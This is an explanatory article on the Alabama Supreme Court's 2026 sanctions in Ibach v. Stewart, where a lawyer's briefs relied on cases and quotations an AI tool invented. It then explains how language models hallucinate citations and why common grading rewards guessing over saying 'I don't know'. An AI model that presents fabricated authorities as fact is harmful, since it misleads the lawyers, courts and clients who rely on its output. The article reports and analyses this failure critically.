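# Ibach v. Stewart: the Alabama Supreme Court's sanctions over case citations invented by AI

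## The trust dispute, the appeal and the ruling of April 24, 2026

*Ibach v. Stewart* is a decision of the Supreme Court of Alabama in a family dispute over two trusts. On April 24, 2026, the court dismissed an appeal that Laurie Ibach and her brother Mark had brought against their uncle, Bruce Stewart. It also sanctioned their lawyer, W. Perry Hall of Mobile, whose two briefs relied on court cases and quotations that an AI tool had made up. The court ordered Hall to pay Bruce $17,200, which he had already paid in February, and to pay double the costs of the appeal. He may not file anything more in that court unless another lawyer also signs it, and the justices referred him to the Alabama State Bar for possible discipline.

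The tool produced what are usually called hallucinations, meaning false content that an AI system presents as fact. In legal briefs, these are mainly nonexistent cases, where nobody can find a decision with the cited name and citation, and invented quotations, which the writer attributes to a real source that does not contain them. Hall's briefs had many of both. Justice Chris McCool (2026) wrote the court's main opinion in *Laurie Ibach and Mark Stewart v. Bruce Stewart*. Four justices, including McCool, added separate writings. The brother's name is Mark Stewart in the case caption but Mark Campbell in the text, with no explanation.

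### Two trusts and a lawsuit

In a trust, one person (the trustee) holds and manages property for the benefit of others (the beneficiaries). The person who sets it up is the settlor. Edward and Betty Stewart, the grandparents of Laurie and Mark, each set up a living trust, and the two documents were identical except that the names were swapped. Each settlor could revoke the trust while alive. When the settlor died, the trust became irrevocable and was split into a marital and a nonmarital share. Under the terms of both documents, Illinois law applied, which helps explain why the briefs in an Alabama appeal cite so many Illinois cases.

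Edward died in 2009. Betty's trust originally left whatever remained at her death to her two children, Bruce and Patricia, in equal shares. If either child died before her, that child's share would go to the child's own descendants. Patricia, the mother of Laurie and Mark, died in September 2017, so under those terms her half would have passed to her descendants. But Betty could amend her trust in writing and did so several times. In one amendment, which McCool does not date, she left the whole net estate to Bruce. Edward's trust also gave her a power of appointment, the right to choose who would receive property from it, and she used that power to leave Bruce the nonmarital share of Edward's trust.

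In October 2017, a month after their mother's death, the grandchildren contacted Betty and Bruce, said they were beneficiaries, and asked for information about the trusts. Betty and Bruce refused in November, saying that Betty was the only beneficiary of Edward's trust during her lifetime. They gave a similar refusal to a second request in December, and the grandchildren asked once more in April 2018. Betty died in August 2023. On August 24, Bruce texted Laurie that she and Mark were not beneficiaries because of the amendments. Their lawyer sent a demand letter that November, and Bruce's lawyer replied that Laurie and Mark had no interest in either trust.

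They sued Bruce in the Mobile Circuit Court on July 12, 2024. They mainly alleged that he had exerted undue influence over Betty, that she had lacked the mental capacity to make the amendments, that he had breached his duties as trustee, and that he had interfered with an inheritance they expected. Bruce asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial that a judge may grant when there is no genuine dispute about any important fact and the law entitles one side to win. He argued mainly that the statute of limitations, the legal deadline for suing, had run out because the grandchildren had known since 2017 that they were not beneficiaries. He also argued that Alabama does not recognize a claim for interference with an expected inheritance.

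The grandchildren answered that Bruce had applied Alabama's deadline when the trusts called for Illinois law. They also argued that Bruce, as trustee, had owed them information, and that his concealing the amendments until August 2023 had tolled, or paused, the deadline. After a hearing in October 2024, the dispute shifted to which Alabama statute applied. Section 19-3B-604(a) of the Alabama Code sets a limit of two years after the settlor's death, or six months after the trustee sends the person a copy of the trust and notice of the time allowed for suing. The grandchildren said their claims fell outside that section. They argued instead for the state's two-year limit for injury claims, along with a rule that the time to sue over fraud starts only when the injured party discovers it.

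On December 30, 2024, the circuit court granted Bruce summary judgment on every claim because all of them were filed too late. McCool does not explain how the court calculated this, and the calculation is not obvious, because the grandchildren sued eleven months after Betty's death but about fifteen years after Edward's. One of the main questions they took to the Supreme Court was whether concealment had stopped the limitations period from running, and many of the invented authorities in Hall's briefs concerned that question.

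### What an appeal decides, and how to read a citation

Appellate judges read the record from the lower court and the lawyers' written arguments, called briefs, to decide whether that court made a legal mistake. They don't hear witnesses or use a jury. They affirm the judgment if they find no mistake that matters; otherwise they reverse it and often remand the case, which means sending it back for further work. They can also dismiss the appeal, as the Alabama court did here, which leaves the judgment in place without deciding whether it was right.

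Laurie and Mark appealed, so they were the appellants, and Bruce, who defended the lower court's judgment, was the appellee. The appellant files an opening brief, the appellee answers it, and the appellant may then file a reply brief, which is normally the last one.

Briefs cite earlier cases because American courts decide largely by precedent. The Alabama Supreme Court's rulings bind the state's lower courts, while a ruling on Alabama law from Illinois or Massachusetts can at most persuade. A lawyer who argues that a trustee's concealment stops the time limit from running therefore needs to cite a court that has held this. Rule 28(a)(10) of Alabama's appellate rules also requires an appellant's argument to cite the cases, statutes, other authorities and parts of the record on which it relies. If a brief does not, McCool explained, the court may disregard the argument, since it is not the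 justices' job to do a party's legal research.

Publishers print court decisions in numbered volumes called reporters, and a citation gives the volume and page where a decision can be found. Hall's opening brief cited *Ex parte Seabol*, 782 So. 2d 212, 216 (Ala. 2000).

| Part | In the example | What it tells the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Names | *Ex parte Seabol* | Who the case is about |
| Volume | 782 | Which volume to open |
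| Reporter | So. 2d | The Southern Reporter, Second Series, which prints decisions from Alabama and nearby states |
| First page | 212 | Where the decision begins |
| Pinpoint page | 216 | Where the cited passage is |
| Court | Ala. | The Supreme Court of Alabama |
| Year | 2000 | When the court decided the case |

The volume, series and first page make up the reporter citation. Rich Gause of the University of Central Florida's library gives an example from the same reporter, 773 So. 2d 524, which leads to *Gore v. Harris*, a Florida case from 2000. The second page number marks the page that holds the quoted or cited language, according to LawShelf's *Legal Citation*. Most case names have two parties with a "v." between them, and on appeal the appellant's name usually comes first, according to the University of Akron's *Reading Case Citations*. Alabama instead uses "Ex parte," followed by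 the petitioner's name, for cases in which one party has petitioned a higher court to review or correct what a lower court did.

Every part of Hall's citation to *Ex parte Seabol* is correct. The Alabama Court of Civil Appeals had affirmed a trial court's judgment in that case in 1999, and the state Supreme Court then reversed. In October 2000, Judge Thompson (2000) carried out the Supreme Court's instructions in *Seabol v. Seibert*, a short opinion that reversed the trial court's judgment and sent the case back. That opinion begins on page 217 of the same volume. *Ex parte Seabol* starts on page 212, so it ends no later than page 217 and includes page 216, the page Hall cited. But the sentence that his brief attributed to the decision, about a fiduciary's obligation to disclose material facts, is not on page 216 or any other page of it.

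A new decision has no volume or page number yet, so the justices in *Ibach v. Stewart* leave blanks for them when they cite one another's writings. Until the printed volume appears, lawyers identify the case by its docket number, SC-2025-0106, and its date.

### From the briefs to the ruling

Bruce's lawyers were the first to tell the court, in their answer to Hall's opening brief, that several cases Hall cited did not seem to exist and that several of his quotations were not in the decisions he named. Hall responded in a single footnote in his reply brief, where he admitted misquoting two law journal articles while using an AI tool. The same brief cited more nonexistent cases.

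After reviewing both briefs, the court issued a show-cause order on January 26, 2026, requiring Hall to appear nine days later and explain why it should not sanction him. On February 2, two days before the hearing, he asked to withdraw from the case. He told the court that Vaughan Drinkard, who had represented the grandchildren at trial and had not signed the appeal briefs, would stay on as their lawyer.

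Hall brought his own lawyer to the hearing on February 4. He admitted that many of the authorities in his briefs did not exist and that he had improperly used AI to obtain them. He apologized, accepted sole responsibility and conceded that sanctions were appropriate. He also told the justices that he had reported himself to the Alabama State Bar, and he offered to reimburse Bruce. McCool later wrote that Hall appeared to be very remorseful and noted Hall's claim that he had not submitted any of the fake citations with ill intent.

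That left the clients with an appeal but no usable briefs. On February 6 Drinkard asked the court to let each side file a supplemental brief, which would have given the grandchildren a chance to argue their case from real authorities. On February 9 Hall notified the court that he had delivered a check for $17,200 to Bruce's lawyers, the amount they had estimated for the fees and costs of responding to the fabricated authorities. He paid it more than ten weeks before the court ordered him to.

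On April 24, the court refused the supplemental briefs, dismissed the appeal and imposed the sanctions. It also let Hall withdraw, and McCool noted that the court would probably have disqualified Hall from the case if he had not asked to leave it. Maynard Nexsen's *Alabama Supreme Court Appellate Alert* (2026), the law firm's summary for business clients, came out the same day. It placed the decision among many rulings around the country that had imposed heavy sanctions for hallucinated citations, and noted that Hall's clients had proposed to file their new brief through a replacement lawyer. The circuit court's judgment of December 2024 stayed in place, and the main opinion does not decide whether the claims were too late.

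### The vote

All nine justices took part. Seven joined the main opinion in full: Chief Justice Sarah Stewart and Justices McCool, Shaw, Wise, Bryan, Parker and Cook. Cook and McCool also concurred specially, meaning they agreed with the opinion but wrote separately to add something. The chief justice joined McCool's special concurrence. Justices Will Sellers and Mendheim each concurred in part and dissented in part.

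The decision was divided, as WFTV reported in *Alabama Supreme Court sanctions, fines attorney for AI ‘hallucinations’ in filings*, though the justices voted eight to one to dismiss the appeal. Mendheim agreed with the dismissal but objected to parts of the penalty on Hall and to some of the main opinion's sterner language. Sellers alone opposed dismissal, on the ground that clients should not lose an appeal over their lawyer's conduct. After reviewing the record and the briefs, he found no error in the circuit court's judgment and would have affirmed it, so no justice voted to revive the lawsuit.

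## The false citations in the two briefs

McCool spent more than twenty of the opinion's 54 pages on Hall's citations. For the opening brief, he mostly quoted Bruce's lawyers, who had looked up the authorities before they answered. Bruce had already filed his only brief when the reply brief came in, so the court checked the reply brief's citations itself and listed the faults in page order. Together, Bruce's lawyers and the court faulted 35 different sources.

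| Kind of source | Opening brief | Reply brief | Both briefs, without repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent case | 6 | 9 | 14 |
| Real case with an invented quotation | 7 | 7 | 12 |
| Real case that does not support the point, no invented quotation | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Law journal article with an invented quotation | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Other commentary that does not support the point | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 15 | 23 | 35 |

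Each source counts once per brief, however many times Hall cited it, and goes in the row for its worst fault. A nonexistent case with an invented quotation is therefore only in the first row. The last column is smaller than the sum of the other two because three cases were in both briefs: *Ex parte United Services Automobile Association*, *Ex parte Seabol* and *Janowiak v. Tiesi*. The table leaves out two sources in the reply brief that McCool did not comment on, an Alabama case called *Ex parte Georgia Casualty & Surety Co.* and a section of the *Restatement (Second) of Trusts*.

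The count of 14 nonexistent cases excludes *Janowiak v. Tiesi*, which the table treats as real. Hall gave the correct reporter citation for this Illinois case in the opening brief but a false one in the reply brief. A stricter count could include the second citation as a nonexistent case, making 15. In *Alabama Supreme Court drops the gavel on lawyer who apparently used AI*, a report for the Alabama outlet Yellowhammer News, Brauner wrote of "dozens of cases and quotations which did not exist." That is fair if cases and quotations are counted together, since Hall also attributed invented words to 14 real cases and articles.

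### Nonexistent cases

One of the six nonexistent cases in the opening brief was *In re Trust of Eickhoff*, supposedly a Nebraska decision from 2022. Hall quoted from it and presented it as directly on point for his argument that the claims of undue influence and lack of capacity fell outside Alabama's deadline for contesting a trust's validity. Bruce's lawyers looked up the citation, volume 974 of the North Western Reporter at page 505, and found Iowa criminal cases.

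The other five had Alabama citations. Hall used *Gilbert v. Gilbert* and *Sowell v. Estate of Smith* to argue that Bruce's concealment had stopped the limitations period from running. He cited *Shaw v. Mobile Greyhound Park*, *Ex parte Deepwater Horizon* and *Ex parte United Services Automobile Association* on a separate point, which Bruce's lawyers said the grandchildren had not properly raised in the trial court. The names are believable because Mobile Greyhound Park was a dog track near Mobile, the Deepwater Horizon was the oil rig that exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, and United Services Automobile Association is a large insurer.

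In the reply brief, Hall cited the insurer's case again and added eight more nonexistent cases. McCool reported what the court found when it looked for them at the cited pages and under the cited names.

| Case as Hall cited it | What is at that page | Real case with that name |
|---|---|---|
| *Hughes v. Glover*, 157 So. 2d 299 (Ala. 1963) | A Louisiana case about damage to a car | An Illinois case from the 1890s |
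| *Ex parte United Services Automobile Association*, 78 So. 3d 979 (Ala. 2011) | An Alabama custody dispute between a mother and grandparents | A South Carolina insurance case from 2005, with a nearly identical name |
| *Deroy v. Estate of Baron*, 136 N.E.3d 748 (Mass. App. Ct. 2019) | Four New York cases | A Connecticut case from 2012 |
| *In re Estate of Domhoff*, 217 A.3d 845 (Pa. Super. Ct. 2019) | A dissent in a Pennsylvania gun and drug case | None found |
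| *In re Estate of Lewy*, 885 N.W.2d 345 (Minn. Ct. App. 2016) | A South Dakota case about the estate of a Crow Creek tribe member | An Illinois case from 2018 about a caretaker convicted of battery |
| *In re Estate of Ruesing*, 837 N.W.2d 201 (Mich. Ct. App. 2013) | An Iowa child endangerment case | None given |
| *Gilbert v. Murdock*, 646 So. 2d 953 (Ala. 1994) | A Louisiana case about mineral rights | A North Carolina case from 1802 about enslaved people |
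| *In re Estate of Mankowski*, 132 N.E.3d 578 (Ill. App. Ct. 2019) | Not stated | An Illinois wrongful-death case, decided in 2014 |
| *In re Estate of Mueller*, 616 N.E.2d 1051 (Ill. App. Ct. 1993) | Not stated | An Illinois inheritance case from 1995 |

Six of the nine citations use the name of a real case, and a seventh nearly does. *In re Estate of Mueller* is the closest to a simple mistake, because an Illinois appellate court decided a case with that name two years after the date Hall gave. But Hall described a different dispute. He wrote that the court had imposed a constructive trust (an order making someone who wrongly holds property give it up) after a trustee's undue influence had redirected an estate. The real *Mueller* is about contingent beneficiaries and Illinois's slayer statute, which stops a killer from inheriting from the victim. Hall also misdescribed *Mankowski*. He wrote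 that it let beneficiaries sue over a trustee's earlier self-dealing after the settlor died, but in the real case a widow sued a hospital and a doctor.

The dates in these citations are plausible. McCool identified what is at the cited page for seven of the nine, and in all seven the real decision is from the year that Hall gave for the invented one. Volume 837 of the North Western Reporter, for example, does contain cases from 2013. The series is also the right one for the state each time. But in five of the seven, the page Hall gave as the start of a case is partway through a real decision, so *Ruesing* would have to begin on the twenty-second page of the Iowa decision. This pattern is typical of a citation put together from likely parts, which is roughly how a language model produces one.

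Hall relied most on *Hughes v. Glover*, citing it in five places in the reply brief. He used it for the rule that a wrongdoer may not rely on a time limit when his own fraud caused the delay, and once put that rule in quotation marks as the Alabama court's words. He cited *Ex parte United Services Automobile Association* four times in the same brief, also for the idea that someone cannot benefit from a delay he causes. He seems to have used that case for something else in the opening brief.

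### One citation, four states

The citation to *Janowiak v. Tiesi* has several of these faults. Hall cited the case in the reply brief as 937 N.E.2d 1259, 1273-74 (Ill. App. Ct. 2010), where N.E.2d is the second series of the North Eastern Reporter. He quoted the Illinois court as saying that a lawsuit for breach of fiduciary duty is fundamentally different from a challenge to the validity of a will or similar document. A fiduciary is someone, such as a trustee, who must by law act in another person's interest. The quotation, if real, would have helped the grandchildren argue that the short deadline for trust contests did not apply to them.

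The name belongs to a 2010 Illinois Appellate Court decision, but that decision begins on page 569 of volume 932 and does not contain the quoted sentence. Hall's citation, to page 1259 of volume 937, leads to *State v. Laker*, an Indiana case. The Indiana Court of Appeals later withdrew that opinion and issued another in its place, so a lawyer should not have relied on it even for its actual contents.

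Page 1273, the first of Hall's two pinpoint pages, falls in a Massachusetts case, *IDC Research, Inc. v. Commissioner of Revenue* (Brown, 2010). The case concerned International Data Group's corporate taxes for 1992 to 1994, particularly whether it owed tax on royalties that another company, IDG Holdings, had received. Page 1274 has a decision from a fourth state, the Ohio Supreme Court's ruling on a request for public records from Cuyahoga County. Hall cited page 1274 again two pages later in his brief, where he quoted *Janowiak* as saying that a ruling for Bruce would "transform statutes of repose into tools for impunity," and claimed that every jurisdiction to consider such a result had rejected it. The court could not find those words in *Janowiak* or in any other case.

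In the opening brief, Hall had cited *Janowiak* at its correct volume and page, but with a different invented quotation. Copying that citation into the second brief would have kept the right numbers, so the change suggests that whoever or whatever supplied the second citation produced it afresh.

The real case could have helped Hall somewhat. Michael Janowiak owned shares in a family business, and Angelo Tiesi was the trustee of a family trust that also held shares in it. Janowiak sold his for $1.01 million and later obtained a valuation of about $2.9 million. He sued Tiesi for hiding what he knew. A trial judge dismissed the lawsuit, but the Illinois Appellate Court revived it and repeated the rule that a fiduciary's silence alone can amount to fraudulent concealment. The grandchildren were making much the same accusation against Bruce. *Janowiak* concerned whether a signed release was valid,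 not whether the lawsuit came too late, so it would not have settled their appeal. Hall attributed invented sentences to the case instead of quoting its real one about trustees who keep quiet.

### Invented quotations from real cases

Hall attributed invented quotations to twelve real cases, and he cited *Ex parte Seabol* most often. After misquoting it in the opening brief, he cited it in six more places in the reply brief, twice with a similar sentence about a "duty to disclose" and once with the phrase "trust depends on full transparency." None of this language is in the decision, which concerned whether a realtor could reasonably rely on what his lawyer and his banker had told him, not whether a fiduciary had hidden anything.

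Page 21 of the opening brief cited four authorities for the argument that the claims were not a trust contest. *Eickhoff* did not exist. *Janowiak*, *Ex parte Helms* and *In re Estate of McFarland* were real, but the brief's quotations from them were invented. *Helms* was a dispute over a will, not a trust, and the Alabama Supreme Court held that a person may be capable of making a will without being able to manage everyday business. *McFarland* is a Tennessee case about how to read a will when someone named in it has died before the person who made it. Bruce's lawyers added that the grandchildren had already misdescribed *Helms* in a filing to the trial court. McCool does not say who wrote that filing or whether AI was involved.

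Some of the false quotations were attributed to real cases on the right subject. Hall quoted page 845 of *McGowan v. Chrysler Corp.*, an Alabama case from 1993, for the rule that active concealment tolls a time limit when there is a duty to disclose. Bruce's lawyers could not find that sentence anywhere in the decision. The page does deal with time limits and fraud, however. The Alabama Court of Civil Appeals (1995) quoted a passage from it about when a judge may decide without a jury whether the limit was tolled. The test is whether the plaintiff knew facts that would have alerted a reasonable person to possible fraud, even if the plaintiff did not actually know of the fraud. If anything, this helped Bruce, who argued that the grandchildren had known enough to sue since 2017.

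The most damaging citation was to *Auto-Owners Insurance Company v. David M. Abston and Congress Life Insurance Company*, a 2001 Alabama Supreme Court decision. According to Hall's quotation, if the evidence allows more than one answer, a jury must decide when the plaintiff discovered a fraud or should have discovered it. The court actually held that the fraud claims were too late as a matter of law, so the trial judge should not have let the jury decide. After David Abston had a car accident, his car insurer paid $2,000 in medical benefits to his health insurer instead of to him. He sued, and the jury awarded him $1 million against the car insurer. On appeal, he argued that a judge could decide the timing question instead of a jury only if the plaintiff actually knew facts that would put a reasonable person on notice.

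The justices replied that they had abolished this rule for lawsuits filed after March 14, 1997. Under the standard they applied to Abston, the two years begin once the plaintiff has information that would lead a reasonable person to ask questions and discover the fraud. Abston had received such information in an August 1996 letter but did not sue the car insurer until May 1999, so the court threw out the whole award against that insurer. The decision strongly supported Bruce's side. His lawyers quoted the real passage in their answer and also pointed out that the grandchildren had never brought a fraud claim.

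In the reply brief, Hall repeated the invented sentence, writing in quotation marks that the question is for the jury if "the evidence supports more than one inference" about when the plaintiff discovered the fraud. This time he attributed it to *Kelly v. Connecticut Mutual Life Insurance Co.*, from 1993. The sentence is not in *Kelly* either, but McCool pointed out that *Kelly* does contain a similar statement, that a jury decides when a party discovered, or should have discovered, a fraud that would toll the time limit. Hall could have supported his point by quoting that statement accurately.

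The same is true of *Liberty National Life Insurance Co. v. Parker*, a 1997 case that cites *Kelly*. In Hall's quotation, the timing of discovery is generally a jury question, "particularly where a fiduciary relationship exists." McCool found the principle in the case but not the quotation. The genuine sentence he printed also makes the question generally one for the jury, but it lacks the clause about fiduciaries, which fitted the grandchildren's dispute with their trustee. Hall also cited *Ex parte Ryals* on when an appellate court may consider an argument. The case does address that subject, but the quotation was invented.

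These are the mildest errors in the briefs, but they matter because a lawyer answering a quotation will argue about its exact words. One of the additions made a general rule sound as if it had been written for cases like this one. The genuine sentences in *Kelly* and *Parker* would not have been enough to win the point, since both leave room for Bruce's argument, drawn from the 2001 insurance case, that a judge can decide the question when the plaintiff already knew enough.

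### Real cases about something else

Hall misdescribed the law in five other real cases, though he invented no quotations from them. He twice cited page 818 of the Supreme Court of Alabama's *Ex Parte James* (2002) for the rule that courts presume a fiduciary's self-dealing to be invalid. That case was about how the state paid for its public schools, and the court dismissed the litigation because it concluded that school funding was a matter for the legislature. On page 818, the justices discuss how courts in other states have left such questions to lawmakers, and they don't mention trustees.

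Hall described *Hensley v. Poole* as a case in which a sibling had used fiduciary power to enrich himself at others' expense, but McCool found that it concerned the fiduciary duties that majority and minority shareholders owe in a company. Hall cited *Ex parte Jackson* for the idea that lawyers may develop on appeal an argument they had raised at trial, but it is a medical malpractice case in which the court refused a petition. He cited *Kennedy v. Western Sizzlin Corp.* as a case in which a party had objected to being denied discovery, the process by which each side obtains evidence from the other. The court did reverse a summary judgment in that case, as Hall said, but the decision doesn't mention any such objection.

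The fifth case is *Hall v. Hall*, 903 So. 2d 78. Hall cited page 84 for one proposition and pages 83-84 for another, but the case ends on page 82 and supports neither. Hall said the court had found a summary judgment improper, but McCool saw no sign of that summary judgment in the case's history. An impossible page number is easier to check than a misdescribed holding because the reader only needs to see where the decision ends. Hall also cited page 351 of the invented *In re Estate of Lewy*, but the South Dakota case at that place in the volume has no such page.

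The remaining two false citations are to commentary. Hall said that a comment to section 603 of the Uniform Trust Code, a model law that many states have adopted, warns fiduciaries who abuse their power over a revocable trust, but no comment to that section supports this. He also cited a comment in the *Restatement (Third) of Trusts*, a summary of trust law by the American Law Institute, to show that section 603 does not protect fraud, but that comment defines who counts as a beneficiary.

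### The apology in the footnote

By the time Hall wrote the reply brief, Bruce's lawyers had told him about all fifteen faulty sources in his opening brief. He apologized for only two of them in the reply's first footnote, on page 27: an article by Professor Alan Newman and a 1933 article by Professor John Dawson. He blamed his first use of an AI research tool, which he said had summarized commentary that was hard to find in standard legal databases and had misattributed quotations. He accepted full responsibility for not checking the originals and wrote, "The mistake will not recur."

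Hall said nothing about the other thirteen, which were six cases that Bruce's lawyers could not find and seven in which they could not find the quotations he attributed to them. His explanation that commentary was missing from the databases could not apply to these, because legal databases mainly contain court decisions. He insisted that the legal principle was correct anyway, and claimed that Bruce was dwelling on a citation error because he had no serious answer on the law.

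Hall cited four cases and a section of a Restatement for the principle, which he called well settled. None of the four cases supported it. The first was *Ex parte Seabol*, which Bruce's lawyers had already told him he was misquoting. The second, *Ex parte United Services Automobile Association*, was a case they had already reported as nonexistent. Hall cited it again with one letter missing from the abbreviated name and one extra page in the pinpoint. The third, *Hughes v. Glover*, also did not exist and was new to the appeal. The fourth, *Franciscan Sisters Health Care Corp. v. Dean*, is a real decision of the Illinois Supreme Court. Hall cited it again later in the brief for the same principle, but the Alabama court could not find that principle in it.

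Lowering the Bar's *The Mistake Will Not Recur [Until Two Sentences From Now]*, a post on a legal humor blog, joked that Hall had kept his promise "for one sentence." Brauner wrote that Hall then cited two more cases that did not exist, but only *Hughes* was new. Repeating the insurer's case is arguably worse. Hall could have missed a new fabrication by failing to check it, but he already had Bruce's warning about the insurer's case, which gave the full citation.

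In his special concurrence, Justice Cook found it "hard to imagine how this could occur" unless, perhaps, Hall had been "using AI to craft the apology for having used AI." Cook inferred this from the footnote itself. McCool records no admission by Hall that an AI tool wrote the apology as well as supplying the authorities.

A simpler possibility is that Hall wrote the apology himself and copied the three citations from his own draft without looking any of them up. Ten pages before the footnote, on page 17 of the reply brief, he cited *Seabol*, *United Services Automobile Association* and *Hughes* in a row, in the same order and with the same pinpoint pages.

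## How a language model comes to invent a case

The opinion does not name the AI tool that Hall used or quote anything he typed into it. Hall's footnote called it only "an AI research tool," and McCool's account of the hearing does not name it either. It is therefore unclear whether the tool searched a collection of real cases or wrote purely from its training. Researchers understand the general causes of invented citations fairly well, but that knowledge is not enough to establish what happened in Hall's case.

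### Predicting a citation

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, programs that continue a text by predicting the next token, which is a short word or a piece of a longer word or number. At each step the model calculates a probability for every token it could add. The software picks one, usually from among the most likely, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities come from training, in which a computer adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until it predicts the next token well across an enormous collection of documents. The finished model contains those numbers but not the documents, so it cannot look up a case without a search tool or database.

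Suppose a lawyer asks a language model for an Alabama case in which a trustee's concealment stopped the limitations period. Legal citations are so uniform that a model learns their form almost perfectly. In a dispute over an inheritance, "In re Estate of" and a surname make a likely name. Some of the numbers are predictable too, because publishers number their volumes in order. Each volume therefore corresponds to an approximate year, and a model can learn which one from the many citations that give both. This would explain why the years and reporters in Hall's false citations matched so well.

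But a case's page number can't be worked out from its name. *Ex parte Seabol* starts on page 212 because of the length of the decisions the publisher printed before it, so a model can get that number right only by having learned it as a separate fact. If many training documents cite the case, the correct digits are by far the most likely continuation. If few or none do, many different numbers are about equally likely, and the software picks one of them anyway. The result looks like a correct citation, and it will often lead to a real page because volumes run to hundreds of pages or more. This is how the citation for a supposed Nebraska trust case led to Iowa criminal cases.

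Invented quotations can arise in the same way. After an opening quotation mark, the most likely words are ones a judge might have written on the subject. Unless the model has in effect memorized the passage, nothing makes them match the decision's text. They may still be close to a real sentence, as Hall's quotation from *Kelly* was.

The same thing happens outside law. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three popular chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a believable computer science title and a year between 2002 and 2007. All three titles and years were wrong, as Kalai finished in 2001.

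### Facts without a pattern

Three of the paper's four authors work at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and the fourth at Georgia Tech. Their mathematical account of hallucination covers any program that learns to imitate a body of text. They do not blame hallucination on writing one word at a time, because people also speak that way. The account begins with sorting statements into valid and false, a simpler task than writing.

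Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the training data and the other half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. Any language model can take this test. One simply counts a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a set threshold, which is 1/E, where E is the number of possible false statements. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model's rate of false output is tied to its rate of mistakes on the test:

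error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements, and δ (delta) measures the model's miscalibration, which is the difference between the probability it gives to the statements above the threshold and how often they occur. If a model gets 10% of the test wrong and the last two terms are small, at least about 20% of what it writes will be false.

The factor of 2 comes from the design of the test, in which half the statements are false. A falsehood that the model wrongly passes therefore makes up only half of 1/E of the test, but more than 1/E of the model's output. True statements that the model wrongly rejects count double for a related reason. The model gives them too little probability, and since its probabilities must add up to one, a well-calibrated model has to give the missing probability to falsehoods.

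For citations, V/E is tiny. A case has one correct volume and first page in the Southern Reporter's second series, which has nearly a thousand volumes, so there are at least hundreds of thousands of wrong combinations. The other term, δ, also tends to be small after pretraining, the first stage of training, since a model with a large δ could improve its predictions by scaling some of its probabilities up or down. A model that never made an error would have to be badly calibrated, but one could easily build it from a fixed list of questions and answers, with "I don't know" as the reply to everything else. Hallucination is therefore inevitable only for a model that has learned to imitate text in this way and has had no further correction.

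How much will such a model get wrong? For facts with no pattern, such as birthdays, the paper's answer depends on the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. The idea goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species seen only once, roughly a fifth of future sightings will be of species not yet on the list. In the same way, facts that appear once in the training data indicate how many never appear at all. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact bound is slightly lower:

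error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples, and the bound holds with at least 99% probability. With a hundred million examples and 364 wrong dates for each person, the two middle terms subtract about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, which leaves a bound of 18% for a perfectly calibrated model.

Case law seems to fit this description. Thousands of documents cite a landmark ruling, but a state appeals court's decision about one family's trust may appear in very few. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) reports that 66.9% of the models' references to precedents were hallucinated, compared with 14.8% of their references to statutes. There are far fewer statutes than precedents, and lawyers cite them constantly. The fit is imperfect because the theorem assumes completely random answers, while the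 volume number in a case citation partly follows the year.

Models have also learned a good deal of case law. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) gave models only a case's citation and five possible holdings, or statements of what the court decided. The strongest models picked the right holding about three-quarters of the time, compared with one-fifth for random guessing.

### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

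Developers train a model further after pretraining, partly to reduce false statements. This could in principle teach it to answer "I don't know" when its probabilities are spread across many possible answers. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models discourages this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, and "I don't know" earns zero, so a model gets a higher average score by always guessing.

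They propose telling the model, in the question itself, to answer only if it is more than t confident, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. If the chance of being right is p, the average score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. The table gives the average score for answering at four levels of confidence.

| Threshold t | Penalty for a mistake | 10% confident | 60% confident | 80% confident | 95% confident |
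|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (usual grading) | 0 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.60 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −8.00 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

The paper prints a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but its own formula gives 3. Nine of the ten widely used tests it examined gave no credit for "I don't know," and the tenth gave only partial credit. The paper argues that adding a few tests for hallucination would not help much as long as developers compete on the others. The arithmetic is sound, but it shows only that guessing is the best strategy under such grading. The paper includes no experiment in which a developer changed the scoring and got a more cautious model.

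Demir's main experiment measured how often models guess about legal authority. Each of its 5,314 questions gave a passage in which a court cited an earlier case, and the model had to choose the holding that the court attributed to that case or answer "none of these." In 1,670 questions, Demir replaced the right holding with a similar one from a different case. On those questions, the six text-writing models still picked a holding at rates ranging from 38% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash to 86% for GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model. The rate for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 was 81%.

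Demir ran mostly small, cheap models at low reasoning settings, and larger ones may do better. Choosing from a list is easier to measure than writing a brief, but it is less like what a lawyer asks for. Still, the pattern is the one to expect if the scoring argument is right. The six models rarely made the opposite mistake. They answered "none of these" on fewer than 8% of the questions that listed a correct holding.

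Demir also tested models that return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious of these, Jev, picked a holding on 30% of the questions where none was correct, and answered "none of these" on 26% of the questions where one was. A lawyer using such a tool would see fewer false authorities but miss more real ones.

### What changes when the tool searches first

Many legal research products use a method called retrieval-augmented generation, which searches a database of real documents before the model writes. The software turns the lawyer's question into a search, finds the passages that match best, and adds them to the model's input along with the question. The correct name, volume and page are then part of the text the model continues, so it will most likely copy them. This should make citations to nonexistent cases much rarer.

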